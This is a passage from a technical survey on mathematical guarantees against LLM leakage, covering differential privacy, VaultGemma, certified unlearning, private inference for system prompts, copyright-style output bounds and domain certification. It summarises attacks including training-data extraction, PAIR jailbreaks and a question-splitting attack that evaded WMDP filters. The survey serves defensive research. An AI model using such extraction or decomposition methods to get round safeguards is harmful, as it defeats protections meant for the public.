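| Trained classifier | Unknown | Tested on long attack sessions; unknown for translated prompts in replies | Expected: works for hazardous subjects; unknown for personal facts | Tested: few high-risk jailbreaks, at low cost |
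| Deduplication | Tested: reduces recitation but does not end it | Does not apply | Expected: helps only with repeated records | Expected: little effect |
| Filtering pretraining data | Expected: works if every copy goes | Expected: no protection, because the model still reads its context | Tested: hazardous biology resists long fine-tuning; expected to work for personal records if every copy goes | Expected: works for separable subjects but not for general skills |
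| Localization, or suppression during pretraining | Unknown | Does not apply | Tested on biology and medicine in small models; unknown for single records | Expected: works for separable subjects; unknown in large models |

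## Does differential privacy carry over from training data to the other cases?

The evidence for most of the defenses compared so far comes from experiments, which cover only the attacks that someone tried. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that also holds against attacks nobody has thought of yet. It was designed to let people publish statistics about a group without exposing any one member. It suits a secret that appears in only a few training records, such as a phone number on one web page, but is a poor fit for system prompts and refused answers.

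*Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) shows with an example why exact statistics can't be private. A company announces that its 25 employees earn $500,000 on average. It hires one more person and announces a new average of $505,000. Anyone can work out that the new employee earns 26 × $505,000 − 25 × $500,000, or $630,000, although neither average describes a single person. Differential privacy adds enough randomness that the published result would be nearly as likely without any one person's data.

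### The definition

Let M be a randomized computation, such as training a model, and let d and d′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

The smaller ε is, the less any one record can change the result. The term δ allows for rare failures, and *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) interprets it as a limit on the probability of a catastrophic one. δ has to be tiny, because a procedure that publishes one record at random out of 1,000 satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, yet always exposes somebody.

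Suppose one training record contains a person's nine-digit identity number, and nothing else in the data hints at it. An attacker who studies a model trained without the record has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing the number. If the developer trained on the record with differential privacy at ε = 2, the chance is at most e² times as high, or about 7.4 in a billion, plus δ. If the attacker can try a million numbers on a website, the chance rises from 0.1% to at most about 0.74%, plus δ.

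The protection is weaker for a secret that is easy to guess. Suppose a model trained without a patient's record has a 10% chance of outputting that the patient has diabetes. With ε = 2, training on the record could raise that chance to as much as 74%.

### Clipping and noise

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, developed into a practical method. In ordinary training, each step averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights accordingly. One unusual example can have a large gradient, and so a large effect. DP-SGD changes the step as follows:

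1. It picks a random batch of about L examples and computes a separate gradient g for each.
2. It *clips* each gradient to a maximum length C, replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.3 stays as it is.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by L.
4. It moves the weights using this noisy average.

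Clipping limits how much any one example can contribute to an update, and the noise hides whether it contributed at all. The model still learns a pattern that thousands of examples share, because their gradients add up while the noise stays the same size.

Each training step weakens the privacy guarantee, so the developer must track the total privacy loss. Abadi and colleagues' main theoretical contribution was a way to calculate a tighter bound on that total. For 10,000 steps with σ = 4 and 1% of the data in each batch, the older method gave ε = 9.34 and theirs gave ε = 1.26. For the same training, this lowered the proven limit on a record's influence from a factor of about 11,000 to about 3.5.

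### Why later attacks can't weaken the guarantee

Any attack on the finished model succeeds on some set S of possible models, and the inequality holds for every S. If the attack is randomized, the same argument applies on average. This property is called *post-processing*. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then so is F(M(d)) for any procedure F that doesn't use the original data.

F could be jailbreaking the model, drawing a million samples from it, rounding its weights, training a probe on its activations or fine-tuning it on other text. The guarantee holds even if the attacker has the weights, knows exactly how the developer trained the model and invents the attack years later. Abadi and colleagues even allow the attacker to control all the other training records. None of the defenses against tampering described earlier has a comparable guarantee. DP-SGD can offer one because it limits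 how much of a record gets into the weights.

The guarantee's one condition, which Fioretto and colleagues state explicitly, is that the attacker has no access to the original data. The guarantee does not cover someone who fine-tunes the model on the record itself or finds the record on a web page.

### When many records hold the secret

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record. If they differ in k records, one can change the records one at a time, and each change multiplies the limit by another e^ε. Under this result, known as *group privacy*, ε becomes kε and δ becomes at most k × e^(kε) × δ.

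The guarantee therefore weakens very quickly. If the nine-digit number appears in five records and ε = 2, then ε for the group is 10 and the attacker's chance may be as high as 22,000 in a billion, even before counting δ. With ten records it may be as high as 49%. With 100 records, ε is 200 and the factor e²⁰⁰ is about 7 × 10⁸⁶, which puts the limit far above 100%, so it rules out nothing. The model may still not reveal the number, but no theorem guarantees this.

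Correlations between records can weaken differential privacy's protection even when the records aren't copies of one another. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, studied how far a published result can shift an observer's odds about one person's data. When people's records are independent, the shift is at most a factor of e^ε. If the dataset also includes an identical twin whose record always matches the person's, the exponent doubles to 2ε, and with n matching records it is nε. When correlations are weak enough that the combined influence of all other records on each one is at most 0.5, by Ghosh and Kleinberg's measure, the exponent is at most 4ε. Once that influence reaches 1, their theorem gives no limit.

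### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters and was then the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Private fine-tuning takes less compute, but it protects only the fine-tuning data, not what the model memorized in pretraining. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each training step used about 518,000 sequences, because the noise added for privacy has less effect on a larger batch.

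The protected record, or *privacy unit*, is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (about 770 words), which may hold several short documents or part of a long one. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although most sources contributed a document fewer than three times. Each copy counts as a separate unit, so ε is 14 for a number in a document that appears seven times. The chance of guessing that number is then at most about 0.2%, compared with 7.5 in a billion if the document appears once.

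Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a Google blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that this means the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many. They add that protecting all of a user's data as one unit would be better where the developer can tell which data belongs to whom.

Google ran the prefix–suffix test on about a million training samples. It found no memorized text, even when it counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. All the earlier Gemma models it tested had memorized some.

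A random sample consists mostly of text that occurs once, which models seldom memorize. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a harder test, using about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

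Diwan and colleagues couldn't check which of the passages were in VaultGemma's training data, and a model may complete some common phrases without having seen the passage. But one completion was the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string that identifies a file, and no model could guess that. If Google's guarantee holds, group privacy allows only about a 1 in 80,000 chance that five training sequences would make the model produce text it would otherwise never write. The hash was probably in ten or more sequences, which is too many for the guarantee to limit that chance.

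Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of 200 replies matched real people, though they note that this alone isn't evidence of memorization.

### The cost of private training

VaultGemma is much less capable than ordinary models of its size, as scores from the technical report show.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
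|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy explains only part of the gap, because VaultGemma also uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2.

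Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that a private model states more falsehoods rather than simply leaving out what it failed to learn. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles and checked each claim against the real article. For recent science topics, the real article supported 39.5% of the claims by VaultGemma, a private model, and 50.3% of those by Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same data mixture. GPT-2, which was released before those articles were written, scored 39.1%.

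The same researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts to see how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it. At ε = 30, the model learned only facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none. VaultGemma learned many common facts at ε = 2, so these thresholds don't carry over to training on a much larger scale. Still, the GPT-2 results show that a private model may fail to learn even repeated facts, which the guarantee doesn't prevent it from learning.

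Private fine-tuning can also reduce a model's accuracy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model scored 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 46.2% after private fine-tuning at ε = 3, where guessing would give about 33%. Weakening the privacy guarantee to ε = 8 raised the score only to 48.3%.

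Some of this loss may be avoidable. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) proves that in two idealized language-learning tasks, a privacy guarantee with a suitable δ above zero need not lower the rate of learning. The result doesn't show how to train a large model privately with little loss.

### What the inequality would compare in each case

Differential privacy compares two situations, one with the secret and one without. To apply it beyond training data, someone has to choose what may differ between them. The model in the second situation is the *reference model*, a real or hypothetical model that never had the secret.

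| Setting | What differs | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Private training | One training record | A model trained without the record |
| Certified unlearning | The forget set | A model retrained without the forget set |
| Private inference | Marked tokens in the context | The same model run without those tokens |
| Certified image classification | A few pixels | The same classifier on the original image |
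| Refused answers | Unclear, because the knowledge has many sources | No obvious choice |

The guarantee applies directly to memorized text, but it protects obscure text better than famous text. A page of a novel that appears once in the training data lies in one or two sequences, so VaultGemma's guarantee covers it. The novels that researchers have extracted from commercial models are popular, and passages from them are copied all over the web. Like the number in 100 records, these passages get weaker protection because they are repeated.

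### Certified unlearning

Deletion is where the mathematics transfers most easily. With A for the training procedure, D for the full data, F for the forget set and U for the unlearning procedure, *certified unlearning* requires that for every set S of models,

Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S] + δ,

and that the same holds with the two sides exchanged. This covers the weights as well as the replies. Post-processing then gives the protection that most unlearning methods lack: fine-tuning the unlearned model on other data can recover little more than it would from the retrained one.

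A developer who trained with differential privacy already has such a certificate. To delete one record, U can leave the model unchanged, because the model barely depends on that record. For k records, the guarantee weakens to kε, as before. But Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstract Gradient Training* that private training often reduces performance too much to be a practical route to unlearning. Another approach estimates how the weights would differ without the deleted data. It is fast, but its certificates can be inaccurate for neural networks.

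The certificate also assumes that the attacker sees only the unlearned model, and not the original as well.

A model with an unlearning certificate can still be unsafe. If a model retrained without the deleted data could work out a dangerous procedure from ordinary chemistry, the certified model may be able to as well.

### Secrets in the context

A system prompt is never in the training data, so private training does nothing for it. *Private inference* instead limits how much secret text in the context can change the reply. For two system prompts s and s′ and any set S of replies y to a message u, the requirement is

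Pr[y ∈ S | s, u] ≤ e^ε × Pr[y ∈ S | s′, u] + δ.

When ε and δ are both zero, this is the same as the earlier condition, under which a prompt is perfectly secret but useless. Larger values allow the prompt to be more useful but make it less secret.

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FUSION*, describe a method that works one token at a time. Software first marks the sensitive words in a document, such as names and dates. The model then computes the probabilities of the next token twice, with the marked words and without them. DP-Fusion blends the two:

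p_blend = λ × p_with + (1 − λ) × p_without.

It picks the largest λ, up to 1, that keeps the blend within a set distance of p_without, and draws the next token from the blend. With several groups of sensitive words, it computes a blend for each and averages them. For m groups, this takes m + 1 runs of the model per token, though they can happen in parallel.

The method suits details that the reply doesn't need. For example, a hospital can have a model paraphrase a doctor's note so that the treatment remains clear but the patient's name has little effect on the wording. The method should also limit the leak Fairoze and colleagues found, in which a model revealed a number by avoiding it, because the bound applies to every kind of influence. The guarantee holds only if the software marks every sensitive word and no group of words reveals another.

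System prompt instructions are meant to change the model's replies. Suppose a shop's prompt sets a 14-day refund period, which raises the model's probability of answering "14 days" rather than "30 days" from 50% to 99%. If the operator marks the refund rule as sensitive and sets DP-Fusion's distance limit at 0.1, λ is about 0.31 and the bot gives the right answer only 65% of the time. A looser limit makes the bot more reliable, but its answers then reveal the rule, as they are meant to.

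Repeated queries also weaken the privacy guarantee for a system prompt. After private training, an attacker can query the model any number of times without further privacy loss, because the replies don't use the training data again. A system prompt is used again in every reply, so the losses add up. If each reply has ε = 0.1, then 1,000 replies may have a total ε of 100. Thareja and colleagues avoid this by paraphrasing a document once and answering all later questions from the paraphrase, which counts as post-processing and adds no privacy loss. An operator could do the same with a system prompt, but the paraphrase would make the bot's instructions less precise.

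Other work on private inference defends against a different adversary, the company running the model. In *DP-MIND*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) add noise to a user's documents on the user's own computer before a remote model reads them. A shop, by contrast, wants to protect its prompt from the user.

### Hazardous knowledge

Differential privacy limits what a model learns from one record but still lets it learn what many records have in common. Vadhan gives the example of a study that finds a link between smoking and lung cancer. Anyone who knows that you smoke can now infer that your risk is higher, but they could have inferred it even if you had stayed out of the study. Differential privacy is meant to let people learn facts of this kind.

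Knowledge of how to culture a pathogen or pick a lock is spread over many sources too, so a private model may learn all of it. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* warns that differential privacy doesn't address content safety, and that someone might wrongly use it to justify releasing a model without further review. A private model may be worse at chemistry because it is worse at everything, but differential privacy doesn't guarantee that it will be.

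Differential privacy does cover a dangerous method that appears in only one document and can't be worked out from the rest. A developer could also treat all the documents on a subject as a single record. Differential privacy would then require the model to behave much like one that never trained on the subject, and the simplest way to achieve that is to leave those documents out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach, known as data filtering, without needing differential privacy.

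### Applying the mathematics to inputs

Differential privacy did carry over to a problem unrelated to privacy, which is defending image classifiers against adversarial examples. These are small changes to an image that make the classifier give the wrong label. For example, a sticker on a stop sign might make a self-driving car read it as a yield sign. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats the image as a database and each pixel as a record. Limiting how much any few pixels can change the output also limits the effect of a small sticker.

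Their system, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to an early layer of the network. Post-processing extends the guarantee to all the later layers. The classifier runs many times with fresh noise and averages the scores for each label. Let E_k be the average score of the top label and E_j that of the runner-up. No change within the permitted size can alter the label if

E_k > e^(2ε) × E_j + (1 + e^ε) × δ.

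The factor is e^(2ε) because the attack can lower the top score by a factor of e^ε and raise the second-highest score by the same factor. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 pass the test, since the right-hand side is about 0.57. Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 fail it. PixelDP estimates the averages from a limited number of runs, so it also allows for sampling error.

PixelDP was the first defense with a proof of this kind to work on a network as large as Google's Inception. Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) showed in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* that robustness and privacy have the same definition, applied to different inputs, when both use Rényi divergence to measure the distance between outputs.

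### Why a jailbreak is not a small change

Treating the words of a request as pixels is unlikely to certify a refusal against jailbreaks, because the guarantee weakens quickly as more tokens change. Suppose the model limits the effect of any one token to ε = 0.5, and an attacker adds 20 tokens to a harmful request. By group privacy, ε becomes 10, and PixelDP's condition requires refusing to be e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as complying. Many jailbreaks change far more than 20 tokens, and a translated request may have no words in common with the original.

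A certificate for images also starts from a particular picture with a correct label, and a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. Someone who writes a jailbreak from scratch hasn't altered an earlier request, so there is no original to measure changes against. Lecuyer and colleagues cover only attacks that make limited changes to a given input, and they acknowledge that other kinds exist.

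An assistant also shouldn't ignore small changes in wording. "Which of these mushrooms are safe to eat?" and "Which of these mushrooms are unsafe to eat?" differ by two letters but need opposite answers. A model that kept every word's influence small would resist some jailbreaks, but it would also misunderstand ordinary questions.

Thareja and colleagues suggest that DP-Fusion could limit the influence of instructions that an attacker hides in the context. This is plausible for a retrieved web page, which the operator can mark as untrusted and the model can often do without. In a jailbreak, however, the untrusted text is the user's request, and limiting its influence would make the model give nearly the same reply to every question. A guarantee for refusals therefore needs a different baseline for comparison, such as a separate model known to be safe.

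## Which other guarantees could cover refusals and prompts?

One kind of guarantee limits how much more likely the deployed model is to produce a secret than a reference model that never had it. Another limits how much an attacker learns from the replies, even when every reply looks harmless. Both restrict the model's outputs but leave the secret in its weights.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a guarantee based on a reference model. Copyright law lets an author write something similar to an existing work by coincidence, but not by copying. They therefore compare the deployed model p with safe_C, a model trained without access to the copyrighted work C. In its strictest form, *near access-freeness* requires that for every such work and every set E of possible outputs,

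p(E|x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(E|x),

where k is a budget in bits that may depend on the prompt x. If E contains every text that closely resembles a certain page of a novel, the limit covers near-copies as well as exact ones. Suppose the reference model has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of writing such a text. With k = 10, the deployed model's chance is at most 1,024 times as high, or about 1 in 10²⁷. If the user pastes the page into the prompt and asks for it back, both models will repeat it, and the guarantee allows this.

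Unlike differential privacy in training, near access-freeness applies only to outputs. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model could store its entire training set and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also allows a few bits of leakage, which could reveal a medical diagnosis but not a chapter of a novel.

To build such a model, they split the training data in two so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any work, one of these models, q₁ or q₂, has never seen it. The combined model uses the smaller of their two probabilities for each output:

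p(y|x) = min(q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)) / Z(x).

Z(x) rescales the probabilities so they sum to one, and the budget is log₂(1/Z(x)). Suppose each model outputs a page from its own half of the data 50% of the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. Neither model outputs the other's page, so the minimum is zero for both pages and the combined model outputs neither. Z(x) is 0.5, so the budget is 1 bit.

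### Enforcing the limit one token at a time

A language model has far too many possible replies for anyone to compute Z over all of them. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, enforce a similar limit at each token. They use a small safe model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and a more capable "risky" model trained on a wider mixture. At each step, the method chooses the distribution closest to the risky model's that satisfies

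Σ p(v) log[p(v) / p_safe(v)] ≤ k_t,

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average measure of how far p has moved from the safe model. The solution is a weighted blend, proportional to p_safe^w × p_risky^(1−w), and the method finds the smallest weight w that satisfies the limit. The divergences at each token add up, so if the allowances k_t sum to K, the whole reply stays within a budget of K.

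Suppose there are only two possible next words, and the one that continues a memorized passage has a probability of 1% in the safe model and 99% in the risky one. Following the risky model completely would require an allowance of 4.5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With an allowance of 3 nats, the memorized word's probability could reach about 77%.

When the two models agree on a token, any unused allowance carries forward to later tokens. The method also starts with a smaller budget when the prompt looks like memorized text. He and colleagues tested it on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, using six pairs of models. The method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky and safe models while keeping nearly all of the risky model's fluency and factual accuracy. With a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model and a 70-billion-parameter risky one, it took 1.1 times as long as running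 the risky model alone.

### Many prompts, or one bad one

The near access-freeness budget applies to each reply separately. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness with an arbitrarily small budget and still let a user reconstruct its entire training set through repeated queries.

For example, suppose the reference model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip. The deployed model does the same, except that when someone asks for a given bit of a novel, such as the 500th, it gives the correct bit 53.6% of the time, which is within a budget of 0.1 bits. If the user asks 2,000 times, the more common answer is correct over 99.9% of the time, and the user can move on to the next bit.

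The minimum rule can fail on a single prompt. Suppose q₁ always answers a description of a certain poem with the poem, while q₂ has only a 1 in 2²⁰⁰ chance of writing it. The minimum is zero for every other output, so after rescaling, the combined model writes the poem every time. The theorem still holds, but the budget for this prompt is 200 bits, which is too large to rule anything out. Cohen built these models to expose gaps in the definition and accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings.

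Cohen's alternative, *clean-room copyright protection*, limits the chance that a user copies any protected work, counting everything they do with the model. It assumes that if the same user worked with a model trained without a given work, their chance of producing something too similar to that work would be at most β. Cohen proves that training with differential privacy gives a limit of roughly e^ε × N × β, where N is the number of protected works in the data. With ε = 2 and 10,000 works, guaranteeing a risk below 1% requires β below about 1 in 7 million. The proof also requires that, for each protected work, at most one item in the training data derives from it. Cohen thinks this requirement is feasible for tens of thousands of items but hopeless for pretraining data.

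### Budgets that rule out nothing

Anchored Decoding's budget grows with the length of the reply. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) compares this budget with each passage's *surprisal* under the safe model, −log p_safe(passage), which is high for text that the model is unlikely to write. If the budget is at least as large as the surprisal, the guarantee allows the deployed model to write the passage every time.

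At He and colleagues' setting of 3 nats per token, a 200-token reply has a budget of 600 nats. Vijayavallabh tested 758 protected passages of 64 tokens each, with a median surprisal of about 205 nats, and the budget exceeded the surprisal of every one. Lowering the allowance to 0.5 nats per token cuts the budget to 100 nats, which still lets a model copy a typical 50-token extract, with a surprisal of 160 nats, verbatim in 63% of its replies. This is possible because KL divergence is an average, so the model could use the whole budget on those replies and behave like the safe model in the rest. In the paper's main comparison, language models acting as judges found replies at this lower setting no better than the safe model's, although they found a gain with different sampling settings.

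The method may protect more text in practice than the guarantee proves. In tests with nine pairs of models, a memorized passage began to leak only once the allowance per token was close to the passage's surprisal per token, by which point the guarantee had already stopped ruling anything out.

Vijayavallabh proposes having the safe model write n drafts and choosing one by any rule. No reply can then be more than n times as likely as under the safe model, whatever its length. With 64 drafts, the budget is log 64, or 4.2 nats. However, the chosen reply can only be as good as the best draft, and the largest openly licensed model to pass the paper's checks for memorized text has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

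### Extracting text from protected models

Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, attacked models that combine two others in the way Vyas and colleagues proposed. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on separate halves of a dataset of invented names paired with ten-digit ID numbers, training for 50 passes to encourage memorization. The attacker supplies a name, records the model's next token, adds it to the prompt and repeats.

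An unprotected model revealed 73% of the ID numbers in full. The minimum rule, applied at each token, reduced this to 15%. A variant that multiplies the two probabilities and takes the square root reduced it only to 34%.

Their explanation is that memorizing one token lowers the probability of all the others. Suppose the next token is one of ten digits. The model trained without the ID number gives each digit a probability of 10%, while the model that memorized it gives the correct digit 91% and each of the others 1%. Taking the lower of the two probabilities for each digit leaves 10% for the correct one and 1% for each of the others. These add up to 19%, so after rescaling the correct digit has a probability of 53%.

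Segal and colleagues instead compare how each model ranks tokens relative to its own typical probability, which reduces the 53% to 15%. They also keep only the ten most important changes that fine-tuning made at each step and take everything else from the original model. With both modifications, the attack recovered fewer than 0.1% of the ID numbers, and the models predicted new text about as accurately as before. The budget also became far smaller, although it now limits relative probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. The method still assumes that each secret appears in only one half of the data.

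### Certifying that a chatbot stays on topic

An operator may want a medical chatbot to answer medical questions and nothing else, whatever a user types. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use a small guide model G, trained only on text about the permitted subject. Their method, VALID, works as follows:

1. The main model L writes a reply y of N tokens to the prompt x.
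2. The system sends the reply if log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN, where k is an allowance per token.
3. Otherwise it discards the reply and tries again, up to T times in total, and then declines to answer.

A reply that passes the check was at most 2^(kN) times as likely under the main model as under the guide, and T attempts multiply its chance by at most T. The whole system M therefore satisfies

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y) for every prompt x.

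Suppose k is 5, T is 1 and the reply has 20 tokens. If the reply is about tax fraud, the guide might give each token a probability of 2⁻¹², which limits the reply's probability to at most 2⁻¹⁴⁰. If the reply is medical and each token has a probability of 2⁻⁴, the bound is 2²⁰, which doesn't restrict the reply because a probability can't exceed 1.

The guide never sees the prompt, so no jailbreak can change G(y). Unlike PixelDP's certificates, the limit covers every input.

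Emde and colleagues tested VALID with Llama 3 8B and a 184-million-parameter guide trained on medical questions. Without any restriction, Llama answered 73.4% of a set of medical questions correctly. They then required that no prompt could produce any one of their sample off-topic answers with a probability above 10⁻⁵. Under this limit, Llama answered correctly and the system accepted the answer for 66.7% of the questions. At a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, this share fell to 47.7%.

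The limit applies to one exact text at a time. If a trillion wordings of an answer each have a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, their limits add up to 100, so the limits would still allow the model to give the answer every time. Emde and colleagues say that adding up the limits over every forbidden text isn't feasible, so they certify a sample of those texts.

The guide can also misjudge a reply because it isn't given the question. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns, so the guide might accept it even when a tax chatbot gives it to someone who asks how often to shower. A small guide may also fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. Emde and colleagues conclude that VALID can probably stop a model from answering on other subjects but not align it.

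### What would the reference model be?

VALID adapts a method from Vyas and colleagues, and both guarantees have the same form:

probability in the deployed system ≤ multiplier × probability in the reference model.

The limit is useful only if the reference model is very unlikely to produce the secret. For a refused request, refusal training alone doesn't make a reference model suitable. A jailbreak that works on the reference model raises the limit, so the deployed model can answer too without violating the guarantee.

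A better reference would be a model trained on filtered data, provided it couldn't infer the answer from the data that remained. Like filtering itself, this suits a specialized area of biology better than everyday knowledge about locks. A small multiplier would also keep the deployed model close to the reference on legitimate questions about the subject, which the reference would answer poorly.

VALID's guide has a similar problem, because a general assistant has no single subject with a recognizable vocabulary, as medicine does. Its guide would need to assign a fairly high probability to every acceptable reply and a very low one to every dangerous reply, even when the two use much the same words.

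If a developer has several models but can't tell which are safe, they could use the method in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025). It draws an answer y from one of the models at random and accepts it with a probability of

(average of the s lowest probabilities for y) / (average of all the models' probabilities for y),

where s is the number of models assumed to be safe. Suppose two of five models give a dangerous answer half the time, and the other three give it once in a million attempts. With s = 3, the system accepts that answer about five times in a million. After a set number of rejections, it declines to answer. However, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that the protection weakens sharply if an attacker controls the unsafe models. It also depends on the safe models not sharing a weakness, and a jailbreak that works on all five would defeat it.

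For a system prompt, the obvious reference is the same model without the prompt. That model would almost never write a page of the shop's instructions word for word, so even a fairly large budget would protect their wording. A small budget might still let the bot follow them. For example, raising the probability of "14 days" from 50% to 99% takes about 1 bit. Near access-freeness limits only how much the prompt can raise a reply's probability, while a private-inference guarantee also limits how much the prompt can lower it. Under near access-freeness, the bot could therefore stop saying "30 days" without using any more of the budget.

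This extension of work on copyright is untested. Longer replies that follow detailed instructions would need a budget of more than 1 bit. The coin-flip example also applies, because a customer can collect a little information from each reply. A nine-digit number contains about 30 bits, so a budget of 1 bit per reply could allow the whole number to leak within 30 replies.

### Inferring an answer without forcing it

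All these guarantees limit the chance that a model writes something forbidden, but an attacker may be able to get what they need from permitted answers. If a model refuses to tell someone how to open a neighbour's locked car, they could ask how that type of lock works and what roadside services do when a driver loses the keys. Both questions are reasonable, and the answers together may be enough to open the car.

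*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A *security adversary* tries to make the model write a forbidden output, as in a jailbreak, and either succeeds or fails. An *inferential adversary* tries to work out the forbidden answer from the model's replies, including permitted ones, and can partly succeed.

To measure this, they use the attacker's belief in the correct answer before and after the attack:

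leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before).

Suppose an attacker guessing among four options gives the correct one a probability of 0.25, and raises it to 0.9 after reading the model's replies. Using natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.9 × log(3.6), or about 1.15. Multiplying by p_after gives little weight to changes that still leave the attacker with a low probability for the correct answer. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the leakage is 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

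Glukhov and colleagues tested an automated attack that splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones. A small model wrote three questions for a larger one, Llama 3.1 70B, read the replies, wrote three more and then answered the original question. Filters screened the larger model's inputs and outputs. The forbidden questions, 35 on biology and 64 on chemistry, came from WMDP, and the filters would have blocked all of them if the attacker had asked them directly. The researchers compared the attack with PAIR, a jailbreak in which a model repeatedly rewrites its request.

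| Attack | Attacking model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Times flagged per attack (biology / chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting questions | Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| PAIR jailbreak | Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Splitting questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR jailbreak | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Splitting questions extracted more information than PAIR in all four comparisons and set off the filters less often. The difference was statistically significant in three, but not for Mistral on chemistry. The test may favour splitting, because PAIR had to get a direct answer to a question the filter was built to block. Some of the gain could also come from the attacking model reasoning in smaller steps, since the measure compares that model's beliefs before and after the whole attack.

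### Limiting what an attacker learns

Glukhov and colleagues call their guarantee *information censorship*. It requires that the expected leakage over a set number of queries stay below a limit ε, whichever queries the attacker sends and whichever of the listed starting beliefs the attacker holds. (This ε limits leakage and is not the ε of differential privacy.)

They meet it with *randomized response*, a technique that survey researchers use to protect people's answers. The system sends the model's real reply with probability t and otherwise sends something uninformative, such as an empty reply:

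t = min(ε / L_max, 1),

where L_max is the expected leakage from the most revealing query. If L_max is 1.15 and the provider sets ε at 0.1, t is about 0.087. An honest user would get a real answer about 9% of the time.

If each query leaks at most ε, then k queries leak at most kε plus terms for any dependence between the replies. Those terms are zero if the replies are independent once the attacker's target answer is fixed. In that case, keeping the total within 0.1 over ten queries requires limiting each query to 0.01, and the system would answer about one request in 115. The theorem covers only a fixed list of queries, but the attacker in the experiment chose later questions after reading the first replies.

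A better mechanism could not avoid the cost entirely. Glukhov and colleagues prove that for any system with this guarantee, and for every forbidden question, what an honest user learns from a reply is at most the sum of:

- ε;
- the uncertainty that would remain about the user's own question if they knew the forbidden answer;
- how much the reply would teach an attacker about permitted answers.

For someone asking about French grammar, the second quantity is large, because knowing a forbidden answer about pathogens would not help answer the question. The theorem therefore places little restriction on what that person can learn. For a vaccine researcher whose question has the same answer as the forbidden question, the quantity is zero. The researcher can then learn little more than an attacker is allowed to learn, except through replies that point towards permitted answers.

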